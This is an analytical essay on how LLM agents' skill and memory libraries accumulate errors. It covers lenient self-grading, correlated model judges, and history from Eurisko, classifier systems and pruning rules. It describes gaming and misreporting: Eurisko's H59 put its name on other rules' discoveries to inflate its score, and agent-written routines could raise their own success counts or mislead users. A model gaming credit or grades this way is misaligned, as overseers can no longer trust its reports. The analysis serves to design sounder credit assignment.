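The first is through retrieval. Suppose a library holds 80 correct records and 20 wrong ones, and the agent retrieves each with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored grade and T is 0.5. If the grades are accurate, with 1 for a correct record and 0 for a wrong one, a correct record has a weight of e², or about 7.4, and a wrong one has a weight of 1, so the wrong records get about 3% of retrievals. If the model gives every record full marks, they get 20%. In libraries that ranked records by grade, the wrong records with the most inflated grades were also the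 most reused. This is almost automatic, because a wrong record should be graded 0, so its inflation equals its grade, and the grade determines retrieval.

Inflated grades may also affect how much the model relies on a record, even when they don't affect which records are retrieved. Some agents retrieve by similarity alone but show each record's grade in the prompt. The model may then rely more on a wrong record marked as a success than on one marked as a failure.

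Adjusting all the grades by the same formula can't solve the problem. If two records both have a grade of 1 and only one is correct, any formula that uses only the grade will give them the same result. Telling them apart requires more evidence about each record.

### How corrupted the library becomes

Asadolahi and colleagues also built a model of the loop. Let *p* be the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

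e = e₀ + kp,

where e₀ is its error rate when all the records are correct and *k* measures how much wrong records raise it. The model that grades the results approves a share ℓ of the wrong ones (its leniency) and a share *s* of the correct ones (its sensitivity). The share of wrong records among those it newly trusts is therefore

q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

The library settles at the point where q equals p, because new records then contain the same share of errors as the old ones.

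In a hypothetical example with e₀ = 0.3, ℓ = 0.4, s = 0.9 and k = 0.4, an agent with a clean library fails 30 of 100 tasks. It approves 12 of those failures and 63 of its 70 successes, so 12 of the 75 trusted records, or 16%, are wrong. The share would stay at 16% without feedback, but with it the wrong records raise the error rate to 36.4%. The next batch is then about 20% wrong and the one after that about 21%, and the share settles near 22%.

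The measured values come from BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent must translate into SQL database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts, wrote a query, graded it and stored it, and it never deleted anything.

| | Illustration | Measured on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with clean records, e₀ | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Leniency, ℓ | 0.40 | 0.76 |
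| Sensitivity, s | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Effect of wrong records, k | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Wrong share without feedback | 16% | 28% |
| Wrong share with feedback | 22% | 45% |
| Wrong share observed | – | 42% |

The observed 42% is much closer to the prediction with feedback, which Asadolahi and colleagues take as confirmation that errors compound. But this agent failed 46% of its tasks, and the formula for q gives 42% for any agent with that failure rate and the same leniency and sensitivity, whatever caused the failures. Without memory, the same agent failed 47.6% of the time. If the model had graded those answers just as leniently, about 43% of the trusted ones would have been wrong even without feedback.

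The 28% figure is low because it assumes that the agent would fail only 32% of its tasks if no wrong records misled it. The agent failed 32% of the questions for which it retrieved no wrong record that it trusted, but those questions may be easier. Similar questions often concern the same database, so an agent that answered the neighbouring questions correctly will probably answer a new one correctly too, whatever records it reads.

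Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by measuring k separately within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, and it stayed between 0.32 and 0.40. But another of their results suggests that the problem remains. When they recalculated k as if the agent had retrieved eight records instead of four, without rerunning it, k rose to 0.44. The agent never saw the four extra records, so they can't have misled it. The small increase is what one would expect if wrong records partly mark the areas where the agent struggles anyway.

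### Why a second opinion helps so little

An obvious remedy is to have a stronger model, or several models, check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 of Haiku's factual answers. Haiku had approved 144 of them, and only 15 of those were correct. (That implies a leniency of at least 45%, which doesn't match the 31% they give for Haiku elsewhere.)

A useful checker's verdicts should correlate strongly with the truth, and its errors should correlate only weakly with the original inflation. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the grades and the truth after each checker's corrections. Before correction, it was 0.22.

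| Checker | Verdict and truth | Error and inflation | Corrected grades and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, asked repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved documents | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

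The larger GPT models recognised the truth better than the smallest one, but they also tended to be wrong about the same answers as Haiku. Suppose `fix-dates` reads 03/04 as 4 March in a file from a client who writes the day first. A second model that also reads the month first will approve the result. Comparing the file with the original invoices would reveal the mistake, because the invoices don't depend on how a model reads dates.

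Adding judges doesn't help if they tend to make the same errors. The errors of the two strongest GPT judges had a correlation of 0.69, and when all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a combination of the judges that Asadolahi and colleagues fitted to the correct answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a different setting. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is φ, then n judges are worth about

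n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent ones. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

Asadolahi and colleagues work out how much a checker can achieve. They split its error into a part that repeats the original inflation, βb, and an unrelated part, η. If the agent moves each grade towards the checker's verdict by the best possible amount, the share of the variance in inflation that it removes is

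(1 − β)²Var(b) / ((1 − β)²Var(b) + Var(η)).

If Var(η) is half of Var(b), a checker with β = 0 removes 67% of the variance, one with β = 0.8 removes 7%, and one with β = 1 removes none. The paper concludes that a checker's errors must be independent of the inflation for correction to work, but the formula supports only the weaker claim that any checker with β below 1 can help somewhat. A checker whose errors ran opposite to the inflation (a negative β) would help more than an independent one.

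The check against documents removed the good grade from 123 of Haiku's 144 approved answers, but from none of the 15 correct ones. Downgrading 123 at random would have hit about 13 of those 15. The benefit therefore came from picking the right records rather than from trusting fewer of them. Such checks are easiest for facts that someone has already written down.

### What better grades achieved

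The agent can't look up the right query for a BIRD question, so Asadolahi and colleagues used a method called LUCID, which flags a query that crashes, takes too long or gives different results on two runs. It also flags a query that returns nothing when the question should have an answer, or that searches for a name the question doesn't contain, which suggests the agent copied the name from another record. LUCID then changes the grade of the flagged query's record from success to failure but leaves the record in the library.

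Downgrading flagged records helps on average if the share that are wrong exceeds h/(g + h), where g is the gain from downgrading a wrong record and h is the loss from downgrading a correct one. If g and h are equal, the threshold is 50%. LUCID was correct on 90% of the records it flagged, but it missed many other wrong ones.

| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
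| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

LUCID beat self-graded memory by an average of 2.9 points, or about 44 more correct answers out of 1,534. The 95% intervals are 0.2 to 3.6 points for the first order and 2.1 to 5.6 for the second, so the correction probably helped in both. But the gain was twice as large in the second order, and two orders are too few to show how much it usually varies. The test also lacked a control that downgraded the same number of records at random. Self-graded memory still did slightly better than no memory, so on this benchmark the inflated grades seem to have reduced the benefit of memory without making it harmful overall.

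Errors in the benchmark add to the uncertainty. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found annotation errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller version of the benchmark, and some agents moved up or down by nine places when re-evaluated. All three agents in the table were graded against the same answer key, but correcting it could easily change a gap of 2.9 points. A faulty key also makes agents look more lenient than they are, because when the key wrongly marks a correct query as wrong, an agent that approves the query appears to have made a mistake.

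### Checking lessons as well as grades

Even when an agent correctly grades a task as a success, it has to guess why the task succeeded to turn the run into a general lesson. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without it. A model acting as judge traced 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed. In 20% of all the cases, the memory was wrong. One such memory was a rule that a simulated household task was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp, although the run it came from showed otherwise.

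Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the original run and tells the agent to check that run when a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. With only the lessons, the agent failed 6.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory. With the links as well, it failed 4.5%. When the researchers ran it again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the same tasks. Many of the failures that seem to come from memory are therefore ordinary variation between runs.

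Another option is to test a lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in *When Should Agents Remember?* The agent tries each lesson on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it might mislead, and on tasks the agent can already do. By their count, only 3.6% of the lessons that passed were harmful. But each trial needs an automatic way to tell success from failure, which many deployed agents lack.

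### When a grader's taste spreads

A grader can also be biased toward traits that have little to do with correctness, such as length. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether such a bias could pass through a library to a later agent. For each training question, a model wrote four answers and a biased evaluator chose one to store. A second agent then answered new questions using either these records or records that an unbiased evaluator had chosen. Liu measured how much the two sets of answers differed, with 0 meaning no difference.

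The distance for a bias towards length was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) with an older DeepSeek chat model. It fell to 2.03 when a model summarised and merged the records first, presumably because summaries are short. The distance was 0.00 with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and, in a single run, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bias towards answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

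Liu concludes from a distance of exactly zero that the newer models are immune to this contagion, but identical candidate responses may explain the zero more simply. Liu reports generating all responses at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the four candidates were identical, the biased and unbiased evaluators would have stored the same records, leaving no bias to pass on. The scale of the distance is also unclear. Liu defines it as a distance between evaluator scores that run from 0 to 1, so it can't exceed 1. The reported 13.18 may therefore be in words. The study shows that a grader's preference can spread in this way, but it doesn't establish which models are immune.

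### Is a trusted wrong record self-perpetuating?

A wrong record is self-perpetuating only if its own effects cause it to be kept, retrieved or copied. In the BIRD experiment, a wrong record couldn't affect whether it was kept or retrieved, because the agent deleted nothing and retrieved records by similarity alone. But it could still lead to copies. If the agent imitated a wrong query and approved the result, the library would gain a second record with the same error.

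But in the model of the loop, copying alone can't sustain the errors. With the values from BIRD, adding 10 percentage points of wrong records to a settled library raises the wrong share of the next batch by only about 4 points, and of the batch after that by about 1.5. The library stays 45% wrong because the agent keeps making new mistakes and approving them. Even if the wrong records account for all of k, they cause only about a third of the agent's errors. With a much larger k, each batch would be worse than the last until every trusted record was wrong.

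*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes the same kind of copying in written rules and calls it *error reproduction*. A wrong rule affects how the agent carries out a task, and the agent later derives a new rule from the record of that task. Deleting the original rule leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

To look for this, they flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded less often when it retrieved that rule. In most of six settings, rules descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. The same pattern could arise if the agent uses a rule and its descendants mainly on hard tasks, as it did for the specialist memories in Simsek's simulation. In a more controlled comparison, agents that discarded their rules after each task did better than agents that stored them, by 3.3 to 28.0 points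 across four settings. Storing the rules evidently did damage, but the damage could have come from reusing the original rules rather than from new rules that repeated their errors.

A clearer case is an agent that ranks records by grade and updates the grades after each use. A wrong record that leads to plausible wrong answers then gains credit whenever the model approves one, so the agent retrieves it more often, and the record meets the definition. If the agent grades a record only once, when storing it, an inflated grade still gives the record an advantage, but that advantage comes from the grader's mistake and not from anything the record does afterwards.

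To measure the copying directly, one could put the same wrong record into two otherwise identical libraries, mark it as a success in one and a failure in the other, and count how many later records in each library repeat its error. The LUCID experiment was similar, but it changed many grades at once and counted correct answers rather than copied mistakes.

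## Earlier programs whose rules gained credit they had not earned

Programs that stored, scored and rewrote their own rules existed decades before language models. In one of them, a rule reached almost the highest possible score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. In others, broad rules that were often wrong beat narrow rules that were right. In response, researchers changed how these programs assigned credit, and some of those changes would also suit a skill library.

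### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976. His previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, but Haase observes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the automated super-mathematicians it seemed to promise never appeared. Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10% as the program moved beyond the subjects its heuristics covered. Lenat therefore wanted Eurisko to write new heuristics itself. He adds in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) that young fields often have no human experts to supply them.

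Eurisko stores everything it knows, including its heuristics, as records with named slots. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) includes the record for EnergyGun, a weapon in a war game about spaceships. Its MyCreator slot names the person or heuristic that first made the record. Two other slots hold scores between 0 and 1000. Worth measures how useful energy guns are on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as Eurisko learned to build ships with enough armour to resist them. MyWorth measures how useful the record has been to Eurisko, and it fell from 500 to 400 after the program compared the gun with other weapons and learned little. When discussing heuristics, Lenat simply uses the term Worth.

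Several heuristics often apply to the same task. Other things being equal, Eurisko gives priority to those with a higher Worth score, so high-scoring heuristics are used more, as are high-scoring routines in a library that ranks them by past success.

### A heuristic that signed other rules' work

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first they couldn't see what was so good about it. When they monitored it, they found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

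Lenat never printed the formula that turned discoveries into Worth, but the surviving records show most of how a heuristic could gain credit it had not earned. In a log that Lenat (1981) saved on 20 March of that year, each task has a CreditTo field that lists the heuristics behind it. Some tasks list two, so a heuristic could join the list without displacing the one that had done the work.

The heuristics also wrote these names themselves. The heuristic H1, which proposes specialised versions of other rules, contains a line of code that credits H1. During the run, Eurisko made altered copies of H1. Most of the copies credited themselves, but H1-2 still credited H1. A later random change produced a copy whose code credits H1-2. Credit therefore went to whichever rule was named in the code, and an ordinary mutation could change that name.

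H59 had a further advantage because it acted after Eurisko had rated a conjecture. Suppose, for illustration, that a heuristic's Worth were the average score of the conjectures that carry its name. A heuristic that made ten conjectures, two scoring 900 and eight scoring 100, would have a Worth of 260. If H59 added its name to only the two good ones, its Worth would be 900. It would outrank every heuristic whose failed conjectures counted toward its average, including the one that made those two.

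Putting its name only on successes would also have protected H59 from blame. In the log, Lenat edits a heuristic, H2, with the summary "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". H2 looks up the rules credited with new records, picks out those whose products have led to nothing useful, and deletes any whose Worth has fallen to 175 or less. It would never pick out a rule whose name appears only on good discoveries.

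H59 fits the definition of a self-perpetuating routine unusually well. Eurisko would have made the same discoveries without it, so H59's causal contribution was zero and its whole score came from its effect on the credit records.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, but he doesn't explain what this code did. Protecting the formula for Worth would not have been enough, since H59 could have gotten its score without changing the formula. The protected code would also have had to write the discoverers' names itself, based on which heuristic had actually run.

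Another heuristic, by contrast, led to its own removal. The rule was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem.

A log from 24 March 1981 (Lenat) shows scores rising for another reason. Early in the run, H1 made one conjecture, that H1 was worth specialising, and Eurisko gave the resulting task a priority of 709. Eurisko then made six altered copies of H1. When it next considered a different heuristic, H5, it produced six identically worded conjectures, and the task's priority rose to the maximum of 1000. The copies of H1 probably made most of these conjectures, since copies of H1 did the same thing in the earlier log. Eurisko counted their agreement as additional reasons for the task, although the copies were nearly the same rule. Panels of language models that make the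 same errors have a similar weakness.

### How far the story rests on Lenat's word

Johnson gives a slightly fuller account of H59, without naming it. In his version, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its own name in their MyCreator slots. But Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so his account is not independent.

For decades nobody could check Eurisko. White_Flame recalls in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat kept the code to himself and later said he had no copy. His files were in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, but the archive kept them behind a password until after he died. White_Flame found them in November 2023, and seveno4 has since published a version that runs on a modern computer (*EURISKO*).

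The logs support Lenat's description of the credit system, but they come from a version that started with only 13 heuristics, so H59 presumably appeared later. H59 arose during a run, so the saved code may not contain it. A more useful check would be to run the recovered program many times and see whether similar heuristics appear.

Lenat's own interventions also make Eurisko's scores hard to interpret, because a heuristic's Worth could reflect his taste as well as its results. While Eurisko was designing fleets for the war game, he went through its results about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he "understood and liked". He gave himself 60% of the credit for its victory in the 1981 national tournament. His inspections were also useful, because he and his colleagues discovered that H59's score was unearned by examining the heuristic.

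### Rules that pay one another

John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, took a different approach to credit. In 1978 he and Judith Reitman described the first *learning classifier system*, a program that holds a population of short if-then rules. Each rule's condition is a string of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. For example, 01# matches both 010 and 011. A condition with more # signs applies to more situations.

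Each rule has a strength. When several rules match the situation, each one bids a fraction of its strength for the right to act. A winning rule gives its bid to the rules that acted just before it and set up its opportunity. It then receives the bids of the rules that act next, or a reward from outside if the task is finished. Holland called this the *bucket brigade*, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire.

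If k is the fraction that a rule bids, its strength S changes according to

S ← S − kS + income.

Suppose two rules act in sequence, both start with a strength of 200, and k is 0.1. The second rule bids 20 and receives a reward of 60, so its strength rises to 240. Next time it bids 24. Its strength keeps rising toward 600, where its bid would equal its reward. The first rule receives the second rule's bids, which start at 20 and rise toward 60, so its strength also approaches 600, although it never receives an outside reward directly. The system can therefore credit an early step without keeping a record of the whole sequence.

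Strength also determines which rules reproduce. A genetic algorithm copies strong rules, recombines parts of them, changes a few symbols at random and replaces weak rules with the offspring. This satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, including heredity. An error in assigning credit therefore affects both which rules act now and which rules the system will have later.

### When a broad rule beats the correct one

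Eurisko once broadened a heuristic, H12, by replacing an AND in its condition with an OR. The new version was flagged as potentially relevant much more often but was truly relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. A classifier system can keep such a rule if the rule receives enough credit when it is right.

Suppose states A and B come up equally often. A broad rule recommends action X in both. X is correct in A, where it earns 1000, but it earns nothing in B. A narrow rule recommends action Y in B, where Y is correct and earns 300. For simplicity, let a rule's strength be the running average of what it earns, as in many later systems. The broad rule's strength is about (1000 + 0)/2 = 500, and the narrow rule's is 300. In state B, the system follows the broad rule because it is stronger, and earns nothing. The system averages 500 per decision, but it would average 650 if it followed the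 narrow rule in B.

Tim Kovacs, who analysed this problem around 2000, called such a rule a *strong overgeneral*. It is overgeneral because it is right in some states and wrong in others, and strong because it beats a correct rule in a state where it is wrong. Kovacs also distinguished rules chosen to act from rules chosen to reproduce, since a system could use different scores for the two. If a system used strength for both and only these two rules competed, the broad rule here would have a 500/800, or 62.5%, chance of being chosen to reproduce.

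Making B, the state where the broad rule is wrong, more common doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If only 20% of decisions are in A, the broad rule would average 200 by always acting, less than the narrow rule's 300. But once the broad rule's strength drops below 300, the narrow rule takes over in B, and the broad rule acts only in A, where it earns 1000 every time. Its strength then rises until it wins in B again. If strength adjusts slowly, it hovers around 300, which requires the broad rule to act in about 58% of B decisions. The system therefore still chooses wrongly in nearly half of all decisions.

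Holland's systems often let more specific rules bid a larger fraction of their strength, but this does not solve the problem. A rule loses the strength it bids, so its strength settles where its bid equals its average income, whatever the fraction. In the long run, the broad rule would still bid about 500 and the narrow one about 300.

Kovacs showed that, in tasks with a single decision, strong overgenerals can arise only if correct actions earn different amounts in different states. If Y earned 1000 in state B, the narrow rule would easily win. Tasks with many steps usually create such differences because the system discounts more distant rewards. With a discount of 10% per step, a correct action ten steps before a reward of 1000 is worth about 349. A rule that is correct near the goal but wrong further back can then outbid the correct rules there.

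### Wilson's remedy

In Stewart Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, each rule has a prediction p of its payoff and an error ε, the average gap between that prediction and the actual payoffs. The rule's fitness, which governs reproduction, depends on how small ε is rather than on how large p is.

| Rule | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A or B, do X | 1000 | 0 | about 500 | about 500 |
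| In B, do Y | – | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| In B, do X | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a common version of XCS, a rule with an error below a small tolerance ε₀ has an accuracy of 1. Above that, its accuracy is

κ = 0.1 · (ε/ε₀)⁻⁵.

With a tolerance of 10, the broad rule's accuracy is 0.1 × 50⁻⁵, or about 3 in 10 billion. A rule's fitness is its accuracy relative to that of other rules recommending the same action in the same situation, so the broad rule has almost no fitness in B once the rule in the last row exists.

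XCS needs that last rule to choose correctly in B, although a system based on strength would delete it because the action it recommends earns nothing. To estimate what an action will earn, XCS averages the predictions of the rules that recommend it, weighted by their fitness. Without the last rule, the only prediction for X in B would be the broad rule's 500, which would beat the 300 for Y. With it, the estimate for X falls to almost zero, and XCS chooses Y. Knowing reliably that something fails is therefore valuable, which is easy to overlook in a library that stores only successes.

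In XCS, the broader of two equally accurate rules still tends to spread. XCS breeds rules from among those that apply to the current situation, so a rule that applies to more situations has more chances to reproduce.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum thought that the remaining problems came from badly designed markets. In Holland's systems, several rules can act at once. If three rules are active when a reward of 60 arrives, and each receives the full amount, the system has created 120 extra units of strength. If one of the three contributed nothing, it still gains as much as the two that produced the reward. Splitting the reward equally would avoid creating extra strength, but that rule would still receive 20 units that should have gone to the other two.

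In the late 1990s Baum designed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, around two principles. Money is conserved, so agents can gain it only from each other or from outside rewards. And everything has an owner. Agents, which are small programs, take part in an auction for the right to act on the whole problem. The winner pays the previous owner, makes its changes and sells the problem in the next auction. If p₁ to pₙ are the successive prices and R is the final reward, the agents' combined profit is

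(p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂) + … + (R − pₙ) = R − p₁.

The payments in the middle cancel out, so the agents as a group can profit only by solving problems.

Suppose the problem is to stack blocks in a given order. An agent buys the current arrangement for 40, puts the right block in place and sells the result for 55, earning 15. If another agent then pays 55 and changes nothing, there is no reason to expect the next buyer to pay more than 55. An agent that imitated H59 would also gain little, because signing a finished stack wouldn't entitle it to a share of the sale. Agents that run out of money disappear, while wealthy ones create new agents.

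This protection depends on competition and on buyers who judge the problem well. If nobody else bids, an idle agent might buy the arrangement for 5 and resell it for 55. An agent could also profit by making an unsolved problem look nearly solved, but the buyers it misled would lose money and eventually leave the market.

In 2000, Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that a version of this economy, starting from random code, learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. The competing methods they considered solved problems with stacks of at most 8 blocks. This shows that the whole design can work, but not how much each principle contributed.

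### What applies to language-model libraries

The lesson from H59 applies most directly where an agent can write to its own library. If a routine's success count is stored in the same file as the routine, a script in the routine, or a sentence telling the agent to update the count, could raise its score. The harness can prevent this by storing the counts where the agent can't change them and keeping its own record of which routines the agent loaded. Systems that ask the agent which routine helped are harder to protect, because a routine's text could influence the answer. Protecting the counts also wouldn't stop `tidy-sheet` from benefiting from "cleaned and checked", because that line influences the user, and the harness would accurately record the user's verdict.

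Libraries can also reward breadth, as classifier systems do. `tidy-sheet` succeeds 95% of the time and `repair-totals` 70%, because `tidy-sheet` is used on easier files. If a user asks the agent to "clean up the quarterly report" and the totals are broken, `tidy-sheet` has the better-matching description and the higher score, but only `repair-totals` can fix the problem.

Wilson's solution transfers less well, because accuracy in XCS means predictable payoffs. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a routine that succeeds with probability q has an average error of 2q(1 − q). This is 0.42 for `repair-totals` and about 0.10 for `tidy-sheet` on ordinary files. Fitness based on accuracy would penalise the specialist `repair-totals` for doing uncertain work and favour a routine that has no effect and appears only on easy tasks.

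Most libraries also don't charge routines for being used. When the agent cleaned the March sales file, the library charged neither `fix-dates` nor `tidy-sheet` for its space in the prompt. Such a charge would discourage hitchhikers only if each routine's income reflected what it contributed. A market could not easily measure those contributions, because both routines act within the same run and there is no sale between them to show what each added. In the Hayek machine, misled buyers also lose money, but when a user trusts a bad file, the user's loss may never affect the routine's score.

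Classifier systems could learn from thousands of easily repeated trials, while the office agent seldom sees a report with broken totals. Classifier systems also copied successful rules automatically, whereas a library usually keeps one copy of a routine until the agent revises it. H59 ran as part of Eurisko's control loop, but a written procedure has no effect until an agent retrieves it and chooses to follow it.

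## What pruning rules keep and what they delete

An agent that never deletes a routine keeps the routines that are useful only in rare cases, but it also keeps the useless ones. In Song and Wei's experiment, a library of 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points even though it still contained every skill that helped. Pruning limits this harm, but it can also do lasting damage, because a routine removed from active use can't receive any more credit.

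### The utility problem

Steven Minton studied this trade-off in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a program that solved problems such as stacking blocks and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY could solve these problems by searching through possible steps, and it learned rules about which steps to try or skip, but checking whether a rule applied also took time. In *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, Minton (1988) pointed out that a learned rule is useful only if it saves more time in total than the program spends checking it. When the checks take more time than the rules save, learning makes the program slower, which is called the *utility problem*.

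Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, quote the formula that Minton used to score a rule:

utility = (frequency of use × average saving) − matching cost.

Suppose one routine saves 10 seconds on 5% of tasks, another saves 1 second on 60% of tasks, and checking either one takes 0.2 seconds per task. The rare routine scores 0.05 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the common one scores 0.60 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4. The common routine ranks higher, although the rare one saves ten times as much time each time it is used.

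PRODIGY would have kept both, since it deleted only rules with negative utility. The rare routine's utility would fall below zero if its tasks made up less than 2% of the total. The ranking matters when a library can hold only a fixed number of routines and must delete one.

Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge* reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Zito-Wolf also noticed that ineffective rules could dilute the savings PRODIGY attributed to good ones, so it sometimes scored good rules too low. COMPOSER, a later system, judged each rule by what it added to the rules already adopted.

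The formula also limits the size of a library indirectly, because each routine tends to be used less often as the library grows. Suppose an agent has saved ten interchangeable date functions and uses them equally often. Each saves 1 second on 6% of tasks and scores −0.14. Deleting all ten at once would leave the agent with no date function, but if it deletes one at a time and recalculates the scores after each deletion, it stops at three, when each handles 20% of tasks and scores exactly zero.

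*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes the problem of individual rules that take a great deal of computation to check from the problem of accumulating many rules. A skill library mostly faces the second problem, since one more description adds little to a prompt but two hundred add a lot. Much of the harm from accumulation also falls on other routines. In Song and Wei's coin-counting task, `video-frame-extraction` did harm mainly because agents loaded it and overlooked better skills. Minton's formula would not count that harm against it.

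### Deleting the only routine that works

If PRODIGY deleted a good rule, it could still solve the problem by searching for longer. Smyth and Keane pointed out that deletion can do more harm in *case-based reasoning*, where a program solves a new problem by adapting a stored case. If no suitable case remains, the program can't solve the problem at all.

An agent built on a language model can need some stored routines to get a task right and others only to do it faster. The office agent could probably convert dates without `fix-dates`, only more slowly, but it gets broken totals wrong without `repair-totals`.

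Smyth and Keane therefore proposed deleting cases based on which problems the remaining cases could still solve. They treated the stored cases as a sample of future problems and worked out which cases could solve which others. They used this to sort the cases into four types, which their rule deletes in the order shown.

| Order | Type | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auxiliary | Another case solves everything it solves, and more |
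| 2 | Support | Several cases solve the same set of problems |
| 3 | Spanning | It connects areas that other cases already cover |
| 4 | Pivotal | No other case can solve its problem |

The program updates the types after each deletion. Two equivalent date functions would form a support group, but once the agent deleted one, the other would become pivotal, so the rule is unlikely to delete both.

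Smyth and Keane tested their rule on a program that valued houses. The program began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and it could store up to 75. Once it reached that limit, it had to delete a case for each one it added. By the end, it could still solve every problem under Smyth and Keane's rule, compared with 80% under Minton's formula and 86% under random deletion.

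Deleting by utility was no better than deleting at random, probably because cases that nothing else covers tend to be unusual, so they rarely come up. The 6-point gap between the two could easily be chance in a single small library. The gap between both of them and 100% is less likely to be chance, and it reappeared when Smyth and Keane varied the size limit. With room for just over 25 cases, their rule preserved about 90% of the program's ability, compared with about 60% for the other two.

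Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, argued that the range of problems a library can solve is a poor guide to its performance when some problems are much more common than others. A pruning rule that protects this range may keep the only routine for a yearly task and delete a spare routine for a daily one, even when the spare would save more time.

The rule could also protect mistakes. If a stored case has a wrong answer, adapting correct cases won't reproduce that answer, so the wrong case may look pivotal and be among the last deleted.

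### What simpler rules favour

Most pruning rules use only a date or a count. To compare them, suppose the office agent's library has one routine too many at the start of March. One candidate for deletion is `split-names`, a new routine that separates first names from surnames.

| Routine | Age in days | Last use | Uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fix-dates` | 400 | Today | 800 | 90% |
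| `tidy-sheet` | 300 | Today | 1,000 | 95% |
| `repair-totals` | 365 | 50 days ago | 10 | 70% |
| `split-names` | 3 | 3 days ago | 1 | 100% |

Deleting either the least recently used routine or the one with the lowest success rate removes `repair-totals`. Deleting the least often used routine removes `split-names` before the agent has used it enough to show whether it works. Deleting the oldest removes `fix-dates`, which the agent needs sixty times a month. None of the four rules removes `tidy-sheet`, although it raises acceptance by only five percentage points.

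Pruning by recency favours routines that the agent needs at short intervals. This is useful when the environment changes, because a routine for an abandoned file format will drop out without anyone noticing it is obsolete. Pruning by use count favours older routines, so new ones need a grace period. Pruning by success rate favours routines for easy tasks, as Simsek's specialist memories showed.

Age is the crudest of these measures, but a routine's own effects can't change it. By contrast, the line "cleaned and checked" may raise `tidy-sheet`'s success rate, and a broad description may get it used more often.

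Rules based on use also remove good skills that the model keeps overlooking.

When Xiong and colleagues deleted rarely used routines from three agents' libraries, success rates changed by at most 1.5 points. But an average over all tasks gives rare needs very little weight, so it can hide the harm from such deletions. If the office agent lost `repair-totals`, it would fail about seven more files a year out of 1,200, lowering its overall success rate by only 0.6 points.

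### Hermes Agent's Curator

Nous Research's *Curator*, a documentation page, describes a maintenance program of the same name that prunes skills in the company's Hermes Agent product by how recently they were used. The program runs about once a week, when the agent has been idle for at least two hours. As of late October 2026, it marked a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archived it after 30 by default. Other passages on the same page still gave 30 and 90 days, which are probably older defaults. Users can change both limits.

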